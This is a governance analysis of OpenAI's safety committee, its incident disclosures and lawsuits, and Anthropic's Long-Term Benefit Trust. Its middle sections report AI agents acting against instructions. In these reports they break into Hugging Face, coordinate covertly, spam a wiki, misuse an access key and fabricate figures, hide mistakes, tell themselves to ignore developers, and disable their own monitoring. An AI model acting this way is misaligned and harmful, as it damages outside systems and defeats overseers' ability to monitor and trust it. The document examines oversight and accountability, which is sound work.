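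Under OpenAI's ordinary procedures, managers make decisions and the SSC reviews them. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each release the policy covers, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders studies the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and what remaining risk to accept. He can decide without the group's participation, and he or his designee appoints its members and chair.

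The SSC can review these decisions and require any reports it needs for the board's oversight. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The SSC's right to reports is broader than the chair's right to board papers, because the committee can ask for things that no director has seen. But this right comes from a company policy, and the chief executive or his designee has the final say on changes to it. In September 2024 OpenAI said the SSC would approve its new framework for model launches, but the 2025 policy does not require the committee's approval for later changes.

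In the same policy, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests for major releases, along with its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise this material to protect intellectual property or safety, and the SSC has no stated role in deciding what to remove. The promise does not cover models that OpenAI keeps internal, even if they behave badly.

One disclosure rule deals with competition. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. The public would therefore learn about this kind of commercial compromise, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

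In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, internal response teams investigate safety incidents. The company then works out whether the law requires it to report them and, if so, reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the EU's code of practice.

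The SSC has no stated part in any of this reporting. Its only role in the second policy is to receive material updates to it "for oversight", while OpenAI's legal department manages the updating process. OpenAI must publish those changes and its reasons within 30 days. A report of a serious incident could therefore pass from the response team to the lawyers to a regulator without the committee having any say in its contents, though the committee could still demand to see it.

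According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. No new version appeared in OpenAI's *Safety* news listing between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

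On 18 November OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The announced safeguards may be part of the rewrite, but these two are technical controls that do not affect who makes decisions. If the rewrite weakened the SSC's right to demand reports, the nonprofit would probably have to warn California's Attorney General first.

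### Two boards with almost the same members

The nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company, but when the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight nonprofit directors: Altman and seven whom OpenAI calls independent. They could appoint and remove the company's directors, but those directors were mostly themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company.

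The agreements do little to separate the SSC from the company, since they bar only its chair from the company's board. If the committee still had its 2024 members when the restructuring took effect, three of the four also sat on that board.

The deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was 28 October 2026. In September, the AI safety researcher Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He would meet Delaware's condition by staying off the company's board. California's version requires a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. If so, a new appointment would not be enough.

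The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the company. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so if halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $13 billion. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this interest could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. It would be unlawful for the committee's members to consider the money, but hard to prove that they had.

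OpenAI defends the arrangement by pointing out that the nonprofit and the company have the same mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, it says this makes the mission and commercial success "advance together" and calls its governance the most mission-focused in the industry.

Directors who sit on both boards have no conflicting legal duties on safety and security, because both boards must follow the mission alone on those matters. This is a better argument for the overlap than the shared mission itself, which does not show that directors will check their own decisions. Sitting on the company's board also lets them hear its commercial plans early, whereas DeepMind Health's outside reviewers could not learn about confidential matters at Alphabet.

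The legal argument applies only if the directors agree that a decision is about safety. Suppose managers want to launch a model a month early to beat a rival. The directors could treat this as a safety decision, in which they cannot consider profit, or as a commercial one, in which they can. The same people would make that choice on both boards, with no public definition to guide them. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

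Two other conditions require that a majority of the company's directors be independent and that directors who sit on both boards have yearly training in their duties. But the company's board decides who counts as independent, and the company's chief compliance officer helps give the training. The Attorneys General, who can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect the mission, are a more independent check. Aguilar and Bracy report that California's office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, but they do not say what the investigation covers.

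### What a stock-market listing would change

In June, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidential draft papers for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead. That autumn, Altman said OpenAI would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. He thought that listing during a major change in the models' capabilities could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. But private investors can apply similar pressure, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

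On paper, the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company, because its power to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to create new shares that carry votes for directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it would probably have to give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice, which would allow time for a legal challenge.

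Other shareholders' one way to push back is to remove directors of the company, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the directors in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The required support would fall to about 78% if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%. Even if a removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements. The threat of removal could still make directors more cautious about halting a profitable release.

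A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Shareholders need 2% of a private PBC's shares to sue, which would be $28 billion of shares at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026. After a listing, they would need only $2 million of shares. Investors could not demand that directors consider profit in a safety decision, but they could argue that a decision was not really about safety, so the missing definition would matter much more.

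A listing might also reveal more about the SSC than the restructuring agreements do. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sells shares to the public. A full disclosure would have to explain when the committee can stop a product and what that could cost investors. But Aguilar and Bracy warn that the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies with higher valuations.

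## What OpenAI's safety committee did in its first year under the agreements

Evidence emerged in 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed some models. No public evidence shows that the committee made OpenAI disclose a problem, although OpenAI had many to disclose that year.

### The delays Kolter described in court

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had held up the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a September report on whether OpenAI was keeping to the restructuring agreements of October 2025.

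In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models, the dates, the committee's reasons or the length of the delays. The SSC has reviewed model releases since 2024, so one or both of the formal delays may have come before the agreements took effect. Neither delay can be one of the pauses OpenAI announced later in 2026, because Kolter testified before those pauses.

The cost of the delays is also unknown. Waiting a few days for a missing test result would cost OpenAI very little, but waiting two months while a rival launched a similar model could cost a great deal. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or only because the delays were too short to be worth contesting. A case in which managers objected and lost would be much better evidence that the committee can withstand commercial pressure.

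The informal delays may have had a wider effect than the two formal ones. Managers who expect the committee to ask for certain data have a reason to collect it before they set a launch date. But some of the committee's requests may have been routine, and the models might have been late without them.

The public learned all this from a competitor's lawsuit. OpenAI's customers still cannot tell which models worried the committee or what OpenAI changed before it released them.

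### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

AI agents use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI's agents repeatedly acted against their instructions or got out of their test environments. The table covers seven incidents.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test (July 2026) | Saw warning signs from May; realised its models were responsible about a week after the attack | By 21 July; Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, that its models were responsible |
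| Agents left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki | Date unclear | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| Models reached non-public data on Australian government websites (June 2026) | Date unclear | Unclear | By 16 November, when California described it in a lawsuit |
| A model uploaded a file to a public site so that it could cite it (October 2025) | 25 May 2026 | No outside victim named | 16 September, from OpenAI |
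| A model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then made up earnings figures | 25 May 2026 | Unclear | 16 September, from OpenAI |
| Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to themselves to hide mistakes | 9 July 2026 | No outside victim named | 16 September, from OpenAI |
| An unreleased Astra model told itself to ignore its developers' instructions | 9 August 2026 | No outside victim named | 16 September, from OpenAI |

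OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain, which relied largely on the company's own reports. In May one of its teams noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not realize this was significant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later, without running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend.

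During the following week, OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible for the attack, so it was not hiding its part, and a duty to disclose attacks would have made no difference. A duty to disclose near misses might have helped if it had covered the June finding and set a deadline of a few days, because Hugging Face and others would then have had some warning that OpenAI's agents were behaving strangely.

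OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the attack or had been told about the earlier failures. If staff dealt with the June warning among themselves, it may never have appeared in the board papers that Kolter receives, and he would have had no reason to ask about it.

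OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have meant only its own customers. Outsiders could compare the two accounts because Hugging Face published its own.

Outsiders also revealed the wiki incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

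OpenAI said in its defence that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed a European Union code of practice. Under the code, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. However, those reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and posts on an abandoned wiki fit neither category well. OpenAI was therefore partly right, but the lack of a standard did not prevent it from publishing.

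The incidents that OpenAI itself disclosed were also slow to become public. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI disclosed the file upload and the misuse of the access key 114 days after discovering them, and the Astra incident after 38 days. The file upload happened about seven months before OpenAI discovered it, so most of the delay in that case came before discovery.

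### The misalignment reporting framework

OpenAI published the last four incidents in the table, and two others, on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

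Any employee can now flag a suspected misalignment incident. The Indian Express reported that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, and ITPro noted that technical staff decide whether to publish it. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that employees who want an incident disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them.

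The staff who review a case put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally those involving third parties | None |

The deadlines could lead to much earlier disclosure in the simpler cases. OpenAI discovered the misuse of the access key on 25 May. If it had published the case within 12 business days, the public would have known by 10 June, 14 weeks earlier than it did.

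The track without a deadline is a more serious weakness, because it generally covers cases that affect outsiders. The Hugging Face attack and the access to Australian government data would probably both have gone on this track. Allowing more time in such cases is reasonable, since the affected organisation may need to fix a security flaw before others can exploit it. OpenAI can also issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But it has set no limit on how long disclosure can take, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and it may delay details for legal as well as security reasons.

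In Fried and Sabin's account, the SSC has no part in the procedure. An employee's appeal goes to senior leadership, which also has to worry about revenue, investors and OpenAI's reputation. An appeal to the SSC would instead reach people who are allowed to consider only the mission. The committee could use its right to reports to ask for every case that staff decided not to publish. But it would need to know that such cases exist, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it receives a list of them.

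The framework therefore gives employees a way to argue for disclosure but gives nobody outside management the power to compel it. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin he hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation.

There is some evidence that OpenAI became more open afterwards. In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company concerned only with its image would have preferred to keep that quiet. But California was already investigating OpenAI, so the framework may not have been the main reason for the disclosure.

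### Pauses, restricted access and a shelved model

In August and September 2026 OpenAI also made several decisions that probably cost it revenue. It paused some training of its next flagship model, Astra, for two weeks in August and put a larger training run on hold until 28 August. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down".

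On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

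Later that month OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

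Shelving the release was the clearest commercial sacrifice, because it delayed a product that OpenAI had planned to launch within weeks. The restrictions on Astra also limited what most customers could buy. A two-week pause in training is a less direct loss, though it can let a rival catch up. OpenAI has not published an estimate for any of these losses.

No public evidence shows that the SSC ordered any of these steps. Altman explained the August pause himself, and he or his designee normally decides on releases. The committee may still have been involved. Its earlier requests for delays became public only because Kolter had to testify, and nobody has yet asked him under oath about Astra.

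The decisions are also weak evidence that OpenAI put its mission ahead of profit, because after the Hugging Face attack even a company that cared only about money might have decided to wait. Another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, and it would have hurt OpenAI's chances of a successful stock-market listing. Regulators and outside researchers were also looking for further incidents, which made it harder to keep a flaw quiet.

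Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for pausing, but argued that the company was improvising. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it had to devise the safeguards while Astra was in development. The SSC therefore had no agreed public standard for judging whether Astra was safe enough.

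### What outside groups made of the first year

Not For Private Gain checked 20 conditions in the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mainly because there was no evidence to the contrary. It called three potentially noncompliant:

- the rule that directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security
- the company's duty to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs
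- the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent

The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, so the report did not establish a clear breach of any condition. The grounds for doubting compliance with the mission-only rule were the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, which show that OpenAI made poor safety decisions but not that it made them for money. Staff who resumed the tests in July may have misunderstood the danger. Internal messages or minutes would be better evidence of their motives, but OpenAI has published few of either.

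The finding on resources applies most directly to the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors. There was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A few part-time directors could not check that many themselves, so without their own staff they would have to rely on management's summary.

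Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to this criticism when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He did not mention the nonprofit's oversight, which the agreements make one of its main jobs, though he may have left it out because the question was about research.

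Not For Private Gain also objected that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September resolved this complaint. Christiano's views are unusual for a member of a committee at a company that sells AI. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

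Christiano also wants developers to share evidence about risks and how well their safeguards work. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC therefore has at least one member who publicly favours disclosure. But if he finds that OpenAI is concealing a problem and cannot persuade his colleagues to act, his strongest option may be to resign publicly, as the members of Axon's ethics board did.

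In May, campaigners wrote to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, about the overlapping boards. A year after the restructuring, they published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The campaigners accepted that Christiano's appointment fulfilled the condition on the nonprofit's board, but nine of that board's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. They also thought the timing of the appointment, during an uproar over safety, looked like public relations.

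The campaigners also worried about the directors' personal investments. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. D'Angelo, who was on the SSC in 2024, also runs Quora. Its Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Such ties make it harder for outsiders to trust that committee members ignore profit, as the agreements require, though neither tie shows that D'Angelo has ever favoured a release for financial reasons.

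Both groups were worried about OpenAI's loss of safety staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that the company dissolved over about two years, most recently its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks. The campaigners wrote that OpenAI closed that team right before the Hugging Face attack, although the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) recorded the closure only in mid-August. The OECD classed the closure as a hazard rather than an incident because it had not yet led to any reported harm.

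When a team closes, other teams can take over its tests. The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, apparently still existed in October, when three former employees wrote to it. The closure could still make the SSC's job harder. The committee depends on test results from OpenAI's staff, and a dedicated team has more reason to defend an inconvenient result than people who also have a product to finish.

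California law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law, and Not For Private Gain called it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI could therefore break some of its stricter promises about internal models without breaking the framework that California can enforce.

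OpenAI's first yearly report on its mission could have answered many of these questions. It was due around the end of October, and the company had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the SSC had delayed models, how the committee had learned of safety incidents, and which contract terms define a safety and security decision. None of this would require OpenAI to reveal how its models work, so trade secrets would be a poor reason to refuse.

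### The October dismissals and the letter to the committee

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. The following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the SSC and two other bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and asked them to share it widely inside the company. They wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had talked about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts.

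All three had worked on matters the SSC might want to know about. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research group that examined the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The dismissed employees denied several accusations that they said were circulating. They wrote that they had not leaked information to a news outlet about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor, and that they believed their contacts with outsiders fell within their jobs. Wang said she had opened a sensitive message by accident because the company's IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's email, and that she had reported it within minutes. This is the employees' own account, and it does not settle whether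 OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them.

The letter is still evidence of how information can reach the SSC. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and senior executives. Directors can learn from such conversations about problems that never appear in management's papers. If researchers become afraid to talk openly, the committee loses that source of information, even though its formal rights stay the same.

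The three wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it not to make its models harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring for safety. Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra models had become less useful for monitoring, so the letter confirmed that OpenAI knew of such a decline. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The three feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break that promise.

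That fear has not come true so far. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. It is harder to tell whether employees have become more cautious, because people who decide not to report a concern leave little evidence.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, accusing them of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

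The complaint contains the best available measure of how much OpenAI kept private. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, leaving about two-thirds private. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and others may have been awaiting the end of an investigation. Even so, the public record omits too many incidents to give a reliable picture of OpenAI's problems.

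Bonta got this figure through an official investigation. The SSC could have asked managers for the same count, and perhaps did. But the Attorney General could put the figure in a public complaint, where customers, investors and rival developers could read it.

He also made a claim about motive, calling the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To support this claim, he would need evidence that managers knew of the danger and continued for commercial reasons. The June decision not to stop the tests shows that some staff had a warning, but not that they were thinking about revenue.

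OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. In October he had said that OpenAI had notified affected organisations. Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a section on responding to and disclosing incidents.

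Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into outside systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and OpenAI had earlier warnings. Problems at other labs do not explain why OpenAI disclosed only a third of the incidents it knew about.

Bonta is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum. OpenAI has more to fear from his other demands, which include giving up any profits from the alleged violations and obeying court orders on how it develops and tests models.

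The lawsuit also gives other AI companies a reason to publish less about their problems, because Bonta used OpenAI's own October report about agents disabling their monitors as evidence against it. But he also accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and the 80 incidents came out even though OpenAI had not published most of them. A company that expects investigators to find its incidents anyway has less to gain from hiding them.

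## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. It cannot halt a release by itself, as OpenAI's safety committee can. The board oversees the chief executive and can overrule him, so the Trust's effect on safety depends mainly on whom it picks. There is no public evidence that the Trust has ever changed a commercial decision.

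### How the Trust gets its power

Anthropic wrote a first version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It set up the current Trust two years later, after lawyers and law professors had looked for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the general public might suffer most from a dangerous model but, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with the company. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so Anthropic created a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

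The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect directors but gives it no right to profits. At first it could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each increase depended on time passing or on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the company promised the Trust a majority within four years. The board now has seven seats.

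The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic has since said that they choose successors "in consultation with Anthropic", which leaves unclear whether the company can block a candidate.

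Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The trustees can amend it with the agreement of the board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. But the post also quotes a report that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so two of the largest investors could not have joined such a supermajority.

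### Trustees and directors

Four people now serve as trustees. The Trust has also elected four directors, one of whom has left.

| Person | Background | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Trustee (chair) | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Trustee | Joined before July 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Trustee | Since July 2026 |
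| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | Trustee | Since October 2026 |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Director | Resigned in May 2026 after about two years |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Director | Since May 2025 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Director | Since April 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | Director | Joined by October 2026 |

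Shah is the only remaining founding trustee. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, both specialists in AI risk, had left by May 2024, and the critical post complained that the Trust had not replaced them. (Christiano is now on OpenAI's safety committee.) Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson ended their terms in January 2026, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

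Cuéllar was still a trustee in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but he seems to have left since. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies and listed only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the other trustees. If Cuéllar has left, one of the five seats is still empty.

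The Trust has also been slow to fill its seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that in early October 2026, five months after Kreps resigned, the Trust had not replaced him. loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, had worked out from Anthropic's corporate charter who elects each director. With one seat empty, the Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The others were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive breaks ties, so those three could have outvoted the Trust's directors.

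For much of 2026, the Trust therefore had the power to choose a majority of the board, but the directors it had chosen were not a majority. Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지* dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April. Kreps left the next month, so the Trust's directors could have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks before October.

Critics also object to the kind of people the Trust appoints. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing the social challenges of AI, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). People who have run large organisations know how to question managers, and Narasimhan comes from an industry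 that has to prove its products safe before selling them. But the trustees and directors would need technical help to notice what is missing from a report on a model's behaviour.

### What the trustees can learn and publish

Class T shares give the Trust a narrow right to be notified of certain actions that could greatly alter Anthropic or its business. Examples in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to loops. The trustees can then ask their directors to object.

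Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, said that the Trust can block important decisions, but it can do so only through the directors it elects. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust's Class T shares have no vote on general stockholder matters. The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out.

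The Trust has also had a role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing its models and guarding against their dangers. Under the October 2024 version, before releasing a model they judged to be below a danger threshold, executives had to send the Trust their decision and the supporting report. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic executive who updated the board on serious cases. The trustees could hear about those cases from their directors, but only if the officer had told the board.

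Anthropic's description of the Trust mentions no right to publish and no power to compel disclosure. If the trustees thought the company was hiding a problem, their strongest response would be to replace directors with people willing to reveal it. Those directors could order the company to publish, which is more than most outside panels can do. But the trustees would first have to learn about the problem, and finding a suitable director can take months.

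For three years outsiders had to judge the Trust largely from summaries, because the trust agreement was private. loops called on Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate Voting Agreement that might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, which addressed much of the complaint about secret terms. Rijo's summary of the 33 documents filed that day mentions a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a Voting Agreement.

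The published terms also do not show how the trustees have used their powers. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. That advice is private, so outsiders cannot tell how often the leaders follow it.

### The February 2026 policy change

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company thinks a pause has little value if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as taking a similar position, promising to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

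The argument has some merit, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence over how others build AI. But a pause costs the most revenue when a rival is close, and Anthropic removed the pledge for that situation. The old policy could have made the company give up a large commercial advantage, but Anthropic can now cite competition as a reason to continue.

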